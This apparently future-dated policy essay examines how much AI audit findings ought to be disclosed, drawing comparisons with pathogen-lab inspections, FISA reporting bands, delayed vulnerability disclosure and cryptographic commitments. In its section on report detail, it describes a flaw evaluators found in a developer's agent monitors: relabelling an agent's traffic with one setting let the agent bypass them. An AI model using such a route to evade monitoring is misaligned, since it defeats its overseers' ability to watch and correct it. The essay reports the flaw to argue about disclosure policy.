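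The security expert Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a common elliptic curve, was broken. He added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. An attacker should need about 2 to the power of 128 steps to break P-256. A cryptographer could call the curve broken if a method took 2 to the power of 110 steps, which would be about 260,000 times faster but still far too slow to be practical. By December 5, the mathematician Cook (2026) was considering in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumors were true. No official or company has confirmed any of the rumors.

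The admission may also have helped attackers. According to Soghoian, Valsorda thinks the discovery may be an attack that works on ordinary computers, and most experts had not expected one against these curves. If Valsorda is right, a rival lab that had considered the search hopeless now has reason to begin and a good guess about where to look. The government could have avoided giving that clue by advising everyone to replace all the older methods and saying nothing about stopgaps, but people who can't switch for years need to know which older methods to use in the meantime.

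The admission also makes full secrecy harder to restore. If someone requested the companies' disclosures from the NSA under FOIA, the agency's public statements would probably defeat a Glomar response.

Even so, defenders could do a good deal knowing only that a weakness existed. Moving to the post-quantum standards addresses weaknesses in both elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA, so most organizations could start without knowing which was at fault. Before the warning came out, the Shanghai cryptographer Yu Yu had said in Nature that a company with a practical attack should disclose that the algorithm exists, keep the details secret and give the world time to switch. That works less well for bitcoin owners, because they can't change the network's signatures on their own, and whether to sell depends on which system is weak, which the companies didn't disclose.

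## What concealment costs in public accountability

Anthropic and OpenAI had kept quiet since the summer about what they had found, so someone who sold bitcoin at a loss in early December had no warning. She still didn't know what they had found, so she also couldn't tell whether the people who decided to keep quiet had been right.

Accountability requires that somebody outside an institution know what it found, be able to question what it did next, and be able to impose consequences if the answer is poor. An NCND reply directly removes only the first of these. People keep their rights to ask, vote, sue and take their business elsewhere, but they rarely use them against a decision they don't know about.

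Suppose an auditor finds that a new model gives serious help with a biological weapon. The developer decides its filters are good enough and releases the model. The auditor and the developer both refuse to confirm or deny that there was a finding.

| Who | What they can still ask | What they can still do | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Why the auditor won't answer | Protest, or vote for stricter laws | A known decision about this model to object to |
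| Customers | Whether the filters work | Buy from a competitor | A way to tell which product is riskier |
| Investors | What risks the company faces | Sell their shares | A reason to think the shares cost too much |
| Legislators | Almost anything, at a hearing or by subpoena | Change the law | A reason to ask about this model, unless they get confidential reports |
| Courts | Whatever a lawsuit raises | Order disclosure or damages | A plaintiff who knows there is something to sue over |

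Legislators and courts lose the least, because they can demand answers in private, although judges often defer to officials who plead national security. Customers lose the most, because their only real power is to choose between products, and they would be choosing without knowing whether a hazard exists.

### Secrets the public has agreed to

Citizens can't debate whether to keep a particular secret without learning it. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that citizens can instead openly debate a policy of keeping certain kinds of secrets, and that a secret kept under a policy that survives this debate can be legitimate. They would let officials hide particular facts, such as the name of a source, but not general plans and goals.

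Pozen, who builds on their work, describes how this might unfold. The people first publicly decide how much openness to give up. Officials then keep particular secrets under that authority, and later the people learn enough to judge whether the officials used it well.

Immanuel Kant proposed a related test in 1795, under which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) applies this test to Glomar responses and concludes that they can pass if the public can discuss the legitimate grounds for refusal and there are procedural checks. The entry also points out a weakness in the test, since the result depends on how generally one states the principle. Police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but they can announce that they carry out surprise raids. An institution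 could therefore make almost any secret pass the test by describing it vaguely enough.

A rule of giving the same reply about every AI audit does well on Kant's test. An auditor could announce that it never says whether it found a dangerous capability, and the announcement would reveal no findings. It would also make the rule work better, because listeners would learn that clean audits get the same reply. But an auditor that refused to answer only when it had found something could not publish that policy without exposing its findings.

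Gutmann and Thompson's condition is harder to meet, because it requires a debate as well as a published policy. If an auditor and its clients write the rule themselves and post it on a website, the people who bear the risk know about the rule but had no say in it. It would be much better for a legislature to adopt the rule after open hearings. But voters would also need to know how the rule was working to decide whether to keep it. If auditors hid even the total number of findings, voters would know no more after five years than they did at the start. If the rule had no end date, the public could also never judge the secrets kept under it.

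Published rules are still better than some current practice. The White House has kept its framework for testing AI models secret, so the public can't properly debate even the policy. Gutmann and Thompson would forbid this kind of general secret.

### Why deep secrets are worse

Pozen doubts that even a vote could justify a deep secret, meaning one whose existence outsiders have no reason to suspect. People can sensibly let officials hide the details of a program they know about. But authorizing a small group to pursue policies that nobody else could discover, check or influence is, he suggests, like voting to give up the right to vote. Officials also can't be confident that the public would approve, because they could find out only by telling more people, which would make the secret shallower.

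Pozen's other reasons concern results. Deep secrecy hurts the officials too, because outsiders with useful knowledge don't know to offer it. If an auditor found that a model could help someone evade the screening of DNA orders, a scientist at a screening company might know a fix, but nobody would have asked her. A small, like-minded group is also prone to groupthink. Members who object have few people to appeal to, so they may be more likely to leak. He gives the example of Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who exposed the Bush administration's secret surveillance program by calling the New York Times.

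Most of the argument that concealment weakens public accountability rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Pozen acknowledges that it would be hard to test, because researchers can study deep secrets only after they come out, and those may differ from the ones that never do.

Pozen also considers cases in which deep secrecy might help. Suppose the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovers a new virus and doesn't yet know how dangerous it is. Announcing it could cause needless panic. He answers that the CDC is expert in disease but has no special skill at weighing a possible panic against people's chance to protect themselves. He adds that if the CDC tells nobody, it makes that choice alone. An AI auditor is in the same position. It may know better than anyone what a model can do, but that doesn't make it an expert on how much risk other people should accept.

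A published uniform rule makes a finding a shallower secret, because everyone knows that any audit may have found something. The rule doesn't help when the public has never heard of the model. It then matters who else knows, and as with the lawyers in Pozen's assassination example, telling one legislator would probably do more good than telling ten more testers.

### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

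In the United States, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which inspects laboratories that work with anthrax, plague, Ebola and several dozen other agents that terrorists might use. The program has long published totals while withholding names.

A 2002 bioterrorism law is the legal basis for the secrecy. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the agencies may not answer a FOIA request by releasing a laboratory's registration documents or any information from them that identifies the laboratory. They also may not release any notice that a pathogen escaped or went missing. For inspection reports, an agency withholds the laboratory's identity only if it determines that disclosure "would endanger public health or safety." The law doesn't forbid publishing statistics, and it gives the agencies no authority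 to withhold information from Congress.

*Inside America's secretive biolabs*, published by 13News Now in May 2015, reported the findings of a USA TODAY Network investigation into the program. Regulators had cited more than 100 laboratories for serious safety or security failings since 2003. The CDC had referred 79 to federal investigators, who fined 19 of them a total of more than $2.4 million. Five laboratories had been suspended and two expelled. The CDC wouldn't name even the expelled laboratories. The Department of Agriculture released a spreadsheet of its own cases with almost everything blacked out, including the dates.

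The public therefore knew that regulators had punished some laboratories, but the existence of a violation at any particular laboratory was secret, even from the people living near it.

Both agencies said the 2002 law required this, which seems overstated. Earlier in 2015 the CDC had announced that it was suspending a primate research center at Tulane University, after the news media reported that a dangerous bacterium had escaped there. The laboratories were also free to discuss their own violations, though few would. The University of Hawaii refused to release records, partly citing the 2002 law, although the law's secrecy rules apply only to certain federal agencies. In papers it filed to defend the refusal, the university accidentally confirmed that its laboratories were in a special program for those with repeated problems, and wrote that it was "proud" of this.

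Security is a reasonable argument for hiding some names. A thief looking for anthrax could use the name of a laboratory that loses track of its vials, much as a saboteur might look for a nuclear plant with a yellow mark. The argument is weaker when the violation has nothing to do with theft. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biosafety expert quoted by the university, saw no security reason to hide the names of laboratories that regulators had suspended.

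One case shows how the secrecy affected Congress. The program told Congress that it had "imposed a $425,000 civil money penalty" on an unnamed laboratory after a cow in a nearby herd caught the contagious cattle disease brucellosis in 2008. Reporters checked which states had recorded the disease that year and traced the case to Louisiana State University. They found that the university had appealed and the Department of Agriculture had dropped the fine. The department had never corrected the record with Congress, and an official later said the report should have described the fine as proposed. Congress could have asked about the fine but had no reason to doubt the report.

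The CDC, one of the regulators, had also been keeping its own violations quiet, and a rule meant to keep information from terrorists had spared it some embarrassment. According to *Bioterror Scan for May 11, 2016*, from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, the agency admitted after a FOIA request that its laboratories had been cited six times since 2003 and that a CDC laboratory in Colorado had been suspended around 2007. In CBS News' *CDC labs cited for mishandled bioterror germs*, the agency said that three of the six cases involved sending out pathogens that workers hadn't properly inactivated.

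The reporting led to some changes. In October 2015, White House advisers cited it when they told federal laboratories to be as open as feasible about incidents, and they set a deadline for the program's first public report. In June 2016, WKYC, a Cleveland television station, carried USA TODAY's account of that report. Laboratories had reported 233 possible releases in 2015, and 908 workers had needed medical assessments, tests or preventive treatment. Regulators had suspended three laboratories and referred four for possible penalties.

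The report named none of the laboratories, not even the Army's Dugway Proving Ground, which the press had already identified as the source of live anthrax mailed by mistake to dozens of laboratories. Beth Willis, a safety advocate who lives near several biodefense laboratories in Maryland, called the totals "useless to communities." Several federal agencies did describe incidents in their own laboratories when reporters asked. For example, the report had mentioned two workers at an unnamed federal laboratory who showed signs of exposure to Q fever, and the CDC disclosed that they were its own.

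The Federal Select Agent Program still publishes totals without names. Its *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* lists 273 reports of releases, no suspensions and one referral for enforcement for 2024. Referrals had fallen from four to one, which might mean that laboratories had become safer or that regulators had become more lenient, but readers can't tell which from the totals.

*High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2016 report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, found that the program did not consistently refer cases in which laboratories had failed to inactivate a pathogen completely. According to a hearing transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives (2016), the program had reported ten such failures between 2003 and 2015, and the auditors found 11 more. Years later a House committee was still asking for a list of every laboratory that had paid a penalty,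 as Ripon Advance reported, although the law had never allowed the agencies to withhold such a list from the committee.

Publishing totals was better than publishing nothing, because it let people argue about the program as a whole. But the totals didn't show the canceled fine, the CDC's own violations or the missing cases, which reporters and government auditors found by obtaining the underlying records.

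### Who gains when an audit stays secret

An AI developer often chooses its auditor and may pay it, whereas laboratories don't choose their federal inspectors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. The public rarely sees the contracts for these assessments. The researchers want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Some of the researchers work for organizations that assess AI models, which gives them an interest in more auditing, but they have little reason to exaggerate how easily a client can influence an auditor.

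An auditor that wants another contract has a reason to agree when its client says a finding is too dangerous to mention. Sometimes the client will be right, but outsiders can't easily tell when, just as they couldn't with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's blackout.

The temptation to conceal a finding grows when a developer plans to sell shares, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to do. Suppose a company worth $500 billion offers a tenth of its shares to the public, and an unpublished finding would cut its value by 4% because it means months of delay. If the company hides the finding, the new shareholders pay about $2 billion too much. Securities law forbids a company from misleading investors about important facts when it sells them shares, but the company might argue that a general warning about dangerous capabilities was enough.

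Some findings would raise a company's share price, as OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra might. A company that can choose when to cite safety as a reason for silence will therefore be most tempted to do so about weak safeguards, costly delays and broken promises, which the public has good reason to know about. A uniform rule prevents this selective disclosure because the company can't announce its impressive findings either, but it still hides the embarrassing ones.

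A uniform refusal to confirm or deny also hides how thorough the audit was. Suppose ten of every hundred models are dangerous, and a thorough audit catches nine of the ten while a cheap one catches three. If auditors publish their results and methods, a clean result from the thorough audit leaves a 1-in-91 chance (about 1%) that the model is dangerous, while one from the cheap audit leaves a 7-in-97 chance (about 7%). Customers would have a reason to prefer the first model, and its developer would have a reason to pay for the better audit. If the rule hid methods as well as results, customers' estimate would stay at 10% after either audit, and the developer would lose that reason to pay for the better one.

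Assessments vary widely in depth. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two in which outside evaluators worked inside a company. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The public can allow for those limits because it knows about them. If the evaluators had refused to describe their findings or methods, outsiders could not have judged how thorough either assessment was.

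An auditor could remove much of this problem by publishing its methods while still hiding its results, but a detailed description of the tests might hint at what the auditor was worried about. Auditors paid by the developer and companies preparing to sell shares have clear incentives to hide problems, but nobody appears to have measured how much the payment changes what AI auditors find or publish, or whether companies hide more before selling shares.

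### Confidential reports to regulators

Someone who favors concealment can answer that the public doesn't need to know about a finding if a regulator does. A regulator has experts, can demand changes and won't tell attackers. The European Union's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services already receive some confidential reports. Brundage and colleagues propose giving complete audit reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. METR's work at Anthropic is evidence that an outsider with confidential access can find weaknesses the company had missed.

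But finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The pathogen program had inspectors, fines and the power to suspend a laboratory, and it used them. Yet the reporters found that regulators had let some laboratories keep experimenting while failing inspections, sometimes for years. If only the regulator knows about a hazard, only its own auditors or a persistent journalist can discover that it did nothing. So the evidence supports using confidential reports to supplement public knowledge more than to replace it.

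### Whether publicity discourages testing

Publishing findings might also lead developers to test less. Suppose a test costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of producing a finding whose publication would cost the developer $200 million. The developer will run the test only if it expects to gain more than $25 million from knowing the result, compared with $5 million if the result stays private. Secrecy could therefore lead to more testing and, if developers fix what they find, to safer models.

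In 2016 Daniel Sosin, then acting head of the CDC's half of the program that regulates the pathogen laboratories, made a similar argument. He said that naming laboratories would harm their relationship with regulators and might make them reluctant to disclose incidents. This was a prediction, not a measured effect. There were more reports of releases in 2024 than in 2015, even though journalists had named many violators in between. But the regulators' own reports still named nobody, and the amount of work with pathogens may have changed, so the increase is weak evidence of how official publicity would affect disclosure.

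Charnock and colleagues note that AI developers may worry about outside evaluators uncovering improprieties that create reputational or legal risks. They would let a developer redact sensitive information, but not a finding that was merely unfavorable. The main evidence that publicity doesn't stop testing is that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept testing and announcing findings that their models are dangerous. But those may be the findings that harm them least, and a company that skipped a test for fear of publicity would have nothing to announce.

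Publishing results can also encourage testing, because customers may distrust a developer that stays silent while others publish clean results. A uniform neither-confirm-nor-deny rule removes this pressure to test, along with the penalty for a bad result.

The worry about discouraging tests matters most where testing is optional. Laboratories that handle select agents must by law report escapes, even if they would rather avoid publicity. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its safety rules. That makes it harder to avoid an audit, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

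## Arrangements between disclosure and silence

Hiring an auditor leaves open how much of the auditor's report others can read. There are several milder measures than hiding even the existence of a finding, and the argument for hiding it holds only if none of them would be enough. They differ in what outsiders still learn and in how easily the people running them could cheat.

### Four levels of publication

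Charnock and colleagues set out four options for an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access.

The most secretive option is to publish nothing, not even that the evaluators were there. They tell the company what they found, and attackers have no report to study. Companies may let evaluators in more readily on these terms. But if managers ignore a serious finding, it stays a deep secret, because nobody outside has any reason to ask about it.

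The evaluators could instead announce that a review took place, naming the company, the purpose and the dates. Reporters and legislators would then know whom to question. But people might take the review itself as a good sign. A company could advertise that it had undergone an independent assessment even if the assessors had been appalled.

A summary report adds the main findings, the access the evaluators received, what they couldn't establish and what they recommend. It leaves out most of the evidence, so readers have to take the conclusions on trust. The evaluators and the company may also disagree about what to include. For example, the company might want to leave out a near miss because nobody was harmed, even though it exposed an important weakness.

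A detailed report includes the methods and the evidence. When METR reviewed how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, it reported that the monitors covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic and let it bypass them. A summary might have said only that the monitoring had gaps. An engineer at another company could use the added detail to check her own monitors, but an attacker could use it too if Anthropic hadn't yet fixed the problem.

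Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter and a public reply from the company saying which recommendations it will follow. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the evaluators could publish the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But a company with a good review would have no reason to use the clause, so readers would soon assume that a review without published findings had gone badly, though they might not know how badly.

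### What a company may redact

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a rule for redactions in "We Must Pace the Frontier," an essay posted on September 12, 2026. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, a company could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Amodei conceded that Anthropic's own safety documents, though hundreds of pages long, have a limitation that only outsiders can fix: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

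The rule works well for content secrets. For example, if evaluators discover that an ordinary user can get past a model's biology filters in ten minutes, the company can remove the method as security-sensitive, but it has to leave in the finding that the filters failed.

Two of the permitted grounds can be read too broadly, though. Nearly every unfavorable finding is commercially sensitive because it may drive customers away, so the rule needs to limit "commercially sensitive" to trade secrets and exclude bad publicity. Someone who thinks the existence of a finding helps attackers could also call the finding security-sensitive. Amodei would forbid a company to remove a finding because it is unfavorable but not because it is dangerous, and findings about biological weapons are usually both unfavorable and dangerous.

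Who applies the rule therefore matters a lot. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators to keep editorial control and to state whether each redaction matters to their conclusions. A reader who learns that a missing passage was important can at least be wary of the rest.

Companies have agreed to very different terms so far. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. That is a far broader right than Amodei proposed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied nonpublic information and let METR publish without their approval, although METR removed some context without marking each omission.

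Anthropic and OpenAI have both since expanded these arrangements. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving employee-like access in October, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. This shortfall also affects redaction, because a company does not need to redact information that evaluators never saw.

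Narrowing what evaluators report on can reduce the need for redaction. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the outcome publicly. Apollo tests models for scheming against their developers and had that risk in mind, but the approach could also cover dangerous capabilities. If a developer claimed that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons, the evaluators could report only that the claim was false. A developer could get around this by making only claims it was sure of, so somebody else would need to decide which claims it had to make.

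### A company summary that the auditor signs

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish a summary instead of the full report. If the company wrote the summary, the auditor could attest that it was fair, and an arbitrator could settle any disagreement. The company would control the wording and could protect its secrets, but it couldn't use the auditor's name without the auditor's consent. Similarly, the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted its panel with security clearances to compare the secret and public versions of nuclear inspection reports.

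Outsiders would get the company's account and know that someone who had read the full report considered that account fair. How far they can rely on that judgment depends on the audit. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the researchers don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. For now, then, an auditor can attest that the summary matches the material they saw, but not that the company showed them everything.

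Fairness is also hard to define when a company wants to hide that a finding exists. For example, California's law might allow a vague summary that calls the risk of biological misuse low. This may be accurate if the filters work. But an auditor who knows that the underlying model can give serious help with weapons should hesitate to sign it, because many readers would conclude that the model can't. An arbitrator would have to read the full report in private and decide what an ordinary reader would infer from the summary.

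Arbitration takes time, and the company could release the model in the meantime. The auditor could discourage this by announcing the dispute, though readers would then guess that the company had left out something important. An auditor who wants next year's contract may prefer to sign. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues call for standard contract terms, so companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

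### The same statement after every audit

An auditor could apply the uniform reply rule by publishing the same statement after every audit, changing only the model's name and the date. It might read, "We have completed our audit of this model. We never say whether an audit found a dangerous capability." The public would learn that the audit took place but nothing about the result. This is more secretive than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection letters, which disclose whether inspectors found a problem.

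The auditor could safely add anything it had settled before testing began, such as which kinds of harm it would test for and what access it would have. Details that depend on the result are riskier. Suppose a clean audit takes four weeks, while an audit with a finding takes six because the testers repeat the experiment to confirm it. Anyone who knew the starting date could infer the result from the publication date. The auditor would have to choose the publication date in advance and keep to it, and leave out the number of hours its staff worked.

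As with any uniform refusal, only someone who could read the reports behind the statements could tell a careful auditor from a lazy one.

### Totals in wide numerical bands

American technology companies report secret government demands for their customers' data in numerical bands. These demands, which usually come with a gag order, include national security letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge, and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). In 2013 Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the secret court that handles FISA cases to let them publish more about the demands. They dropped their cases in January 2014, when the Justice Department agreed to let them report rough totals.

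Congress wrote a version of this agreement into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which gives a company four choices.

| Width of band | First band | What the company counts | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0–999 | Each type of demand, in the most detail | Half a year; FISA figures must be at least 180 days old |
| 500 | 0–499 | Each type of demand, in less detail | Half a year; FISA figures must be at least 180 days old |
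| 250 | 0–249 | All types together | The previous half-year |
| 100 | 0–99 | All types together | A full year that ended at least a year earlier |

To report in narrower bands, a company has to combine more kinds of demand, and for the narrowest bands it also has to wait before reporting. Under the first two choices, a company must wait 540 days before counting its first FISA order for a new product, presumably because the figure might reveal that the government had begun collecting data from a service its targets still considered safe.

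Twitter had not joined the 2014 agreement. It sued that October for the right to publish exact figures, including zeros for any kind of demand it had never received. The government argued that exact figures would show foreign adversaries how much surveillance took place on Twitter and when it changed. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let the case continue in 2017 because the government had not justified its limits specifically enough, but ruled for the government in 2020 after reading a classified declaration. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the bands in *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), even under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech. Twitter's lawyers never got to read the classified evidence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

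The bands conceal small numbers well, since a company with one national security letter and a company with 400 can both report 0–499. They are worse at concealing whether a company has received any. The restrictions apply to companies under a gag order, so a company that has never received a demand can say so, and one that reports 0–249 hints that it has received at least one. AI auditors could avoid this by requiring everyone to report a band, including those with no findings.

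Banded reports would also need large enough totals. An auditor that completed twelve audits a year would report 0–99 every time, and the public would learn nothing. A central body could add up the results from many auditors. If it counted a hundred audits and used bands of ten, a report of 10–19 would show that between a tenth and a fifth of audits had produced a finding. Voters could use that to debate whether the rules were strict enough, and attackers would not learn which models to look at.

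Frequent updates could reveal which audit had a finding. Suppose the central body keeps a running total for the year, and the published band moves from 0–9 to 10–19 in a week when auditors finished only one audit. Outsiders would know that this audit had a finding. Annual reporting would make such inferences much harder, but it wouldn't help outsiders detect a false total. They would need the underlying reports for that, just as Congress couldn't tell from the pathogen program's report that regulators had dropped a fine.

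### Publication after a set delay

Software security researchers routinely delay publishing details of the flaws they find. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the fix arrives in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install it.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which manufacturer and product are affected and when the disclosure deadline expires. It still withholds the technical details. Other companies that build on the product can then prepare to pass the fix along to their own customers. The team's members, who find flaws for a living, judged that naming a product would not materially help an attacker find the flaw. Their judgment is some evidence against the claim that merely confirming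 a flaw exists is dangerous, at least for products that everyone already assumes have flaws.

An AI auditor could publish every result six months after finishing the audit. Outsiders would eventually learn what the auditor found and could compare it with what the developer did at the time. If the auditor completed a hundred audits a year and ten of them found a hazard, about fifty results would be awaiting publication at any moment, and the public wouldn't know which five of them reported a hazard.

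A delay works best when someone can use it to fix the problem. If anyone can download the model, attackers will still have their copies when the delay ends. A developer may also ask for more time whenever publication would be awkward, for example just before it sells shares. The auditor can resist these requests more easily if it set the length of the delay before the first test and must publish a reason for any extension.

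Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and followed it with Mythos 5.1 by the start of September, so results published after a six-month delay would have described an outdated model. Customers could still have used them to judge how Anthropic had behaved, but it would have been too late to choose a safer product.

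### Full reports behind closed doors

The auditor could also give its unredacted report to someone with the power to act on it. Charnock and colleagues suggest doing this in stages. The evaluators would first tell a senior employee responsible for safety. If the problem was serious or the company didn't resolve it, they would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, they would send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The contract would define these cases in advance.

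Such a procedure matters most when a company refuses to act. Anthropic fixed one bug less than a day after METR found it, but METR's public account of that review does not describe a formal next step if Anthropic had declined to fix it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be less willing to volunteer for a review that could end with a report to the government.

Outsiders learn little from these arrangements, so they depend on whoever receives the report. A regulator can order changes but can also do nothing, as happened with some pathogen laboratories. A judge can order disclosure, but only if somebody sues, and people rarely sue over something they have no reason to suspect. Leslie James Pickering got a judge to read his FBI form in private because he already had a copy with the CIA's name on it.

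Legislators can question officials and change the law, but secrecy rules may keep them from getting help to understand what they are told. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, attended a briefing on the surveillance program that Thomas Tamm later helped to expose. He could not discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. That day he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate the program under these conditions. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices and released it in December 2005, after the New York Times had revealed the program.

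The envelope did not stop the surveillance. It let Rockefeller show later what he had written, but the public had to trust that nobody had swapped the letter in the meantime.

### Cryptographic commitments

A *cryptographic commitment* serves the same purpose as the sealed envelope without requiring that trust. It is a published code that fixes a hidden statement, so that others can check the statement against the code when its author reveals it. The simplest kind is a hash, like the one Charles Hoskinson posted. With SHA-256, a common way of computing hashes, changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

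Suppose an auditor wants to commit to the result of its seventeenth audit.

1. The auditor writes "Audit 17: finding" or "Audit 17: no finding."
2. A computer generates a long random value, equivalent to the results of 128 coin tosses.
3. The auditor puts the random value in front of the sentence, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. It keeps the sentence and the random value secret.
4. On a date it has announced in advance, the auditor publishes both.
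5. Anyone can now hash them and compare the result with the hash from step 3. If the two match, the auditor has not changed its answer.

Without the random value, the commitment would not hide which sentence the auditor chose, because a reader could hash each of the two possible sentences and see which one matched. The random value forces the reader to guess among 2 to the power of 128 possibilities as well. A computer that made a billion billion guesses a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all for one of the two sentences. The auditor needs a new random value for every audit, because once it reveals a value, anyone can use it to test the two sentences against any other commitment made with that value.

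The auditor might try to cheat by finding two random values, one for each sentence, that produce the same hash, and then revealing whichever answer was convenient. With SHA-256, the best known general method of finding such a pair takes around 2^128 attempts, so this is also infeasible.

### The guessed title

In November 2026, Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's lattice paper, but the hash lacked an effective random value. The title consisted almost entirely of standard technical terms, though it must have seemed much harder to guess than a yes or no. It began "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms" and then named two kinds of lattice and a family of mathematical rings. A specialist who had heard the rumors could have predicted most of these terms.

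If a guesser could break such a title into six phrases and think of twenty possibilities for each, there would be 20 to the power of 6, or 64 million, possible titles, which an ordinary computer can hash in seconds or minutes. Michael DeBono had AI models to help him think of possibilities, and a matching hash would confirm the right title. He never had to reverse the hash, although Aaronson jokingly described this as decrypting the title. Hashing the title together with a secret 128-bit random value would have prevented DeBono from finding it this way.

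Even a well-made commitment would have proved only that Hoskinson knew the title, not how he had learned it. Aaronson's post first described him as one of many cryptographers briefed on the result. Tsai (2026) gives the later wording, "a cryptocurrency executive," in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

An auditor should publish a hash after every audit, because publishing one only after a finding would reveal that there was a finding, much as Hoskinson revealed that there was a secret paper. It should also number its audits and publish only one hash for each. Otherwise it could commit to both answers and later reveal the one it preferred.

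An auditor could still refuse to reveal the answer when the date came. It could make refusing harder by depositing the sentence and the random value with a court or regulator at the start. But a commitment can't show that the answer was true, because an auditor can also hash a false one. A commitment also doesn't warn anyone before the answer is revealed.

Commitments would have helped after the encryption warning of December 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. If each company had published a commitment every month, whether or not it had found anything, it could one day prove when it made its discovery, and the public could judge how long it had waited. But a single hash published in July would probably have started the rumors four months early.

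### The arrangements compared

An auditor can combine several of these arrangements, for example by sending a regulator the full report immediately and publishing the result after a delay. The table lists each one separately.

| Arrangement | What it reveals | To whom | When | Who can detect abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | The findings | The company | During or after the review | People inside the company and the evaluators |
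| Announcement that a review took place | The company, purpose and dates | Everyone | After the review | Mainly insiders |
| Report with limited redaction | Findings and evidence, without sensitive details | Everyone | At least quarterly, if companies follow Charnock and colleagues | The evaluators, and readers to some extent |
| Attested company summary | The company's account and the auditor's view that it is fair | Everyone | After the auditor signs or an arbitrator decides | The auditor, the arbitrator and any body that accredits auditors |
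| Fixed statement | That an audit took place | Everyone | On a date chosen before the audit | Anyone who can read the full reports |
| Totals in bands | Roughly how many audits had findings | Everyone | Once or twice a year | Anyone who can count the underlying reports |
| Delayed publication | The result, and perhaps the evidence | Everyone | After a delay set in advance | Everyone can see a missed deadline |
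| Closed oversight | The full report | A regulator, legislative committee or judge | Promptly, or after someone sues | The recipient; outsiders only through a leak or later inquiry |
| Commitment | Nothing about the result at first, then the answer and proof that it hasn't changed | Everyone | On the announced date | Everyone can detect a changed answer; only people with the audit records can detect a false one |
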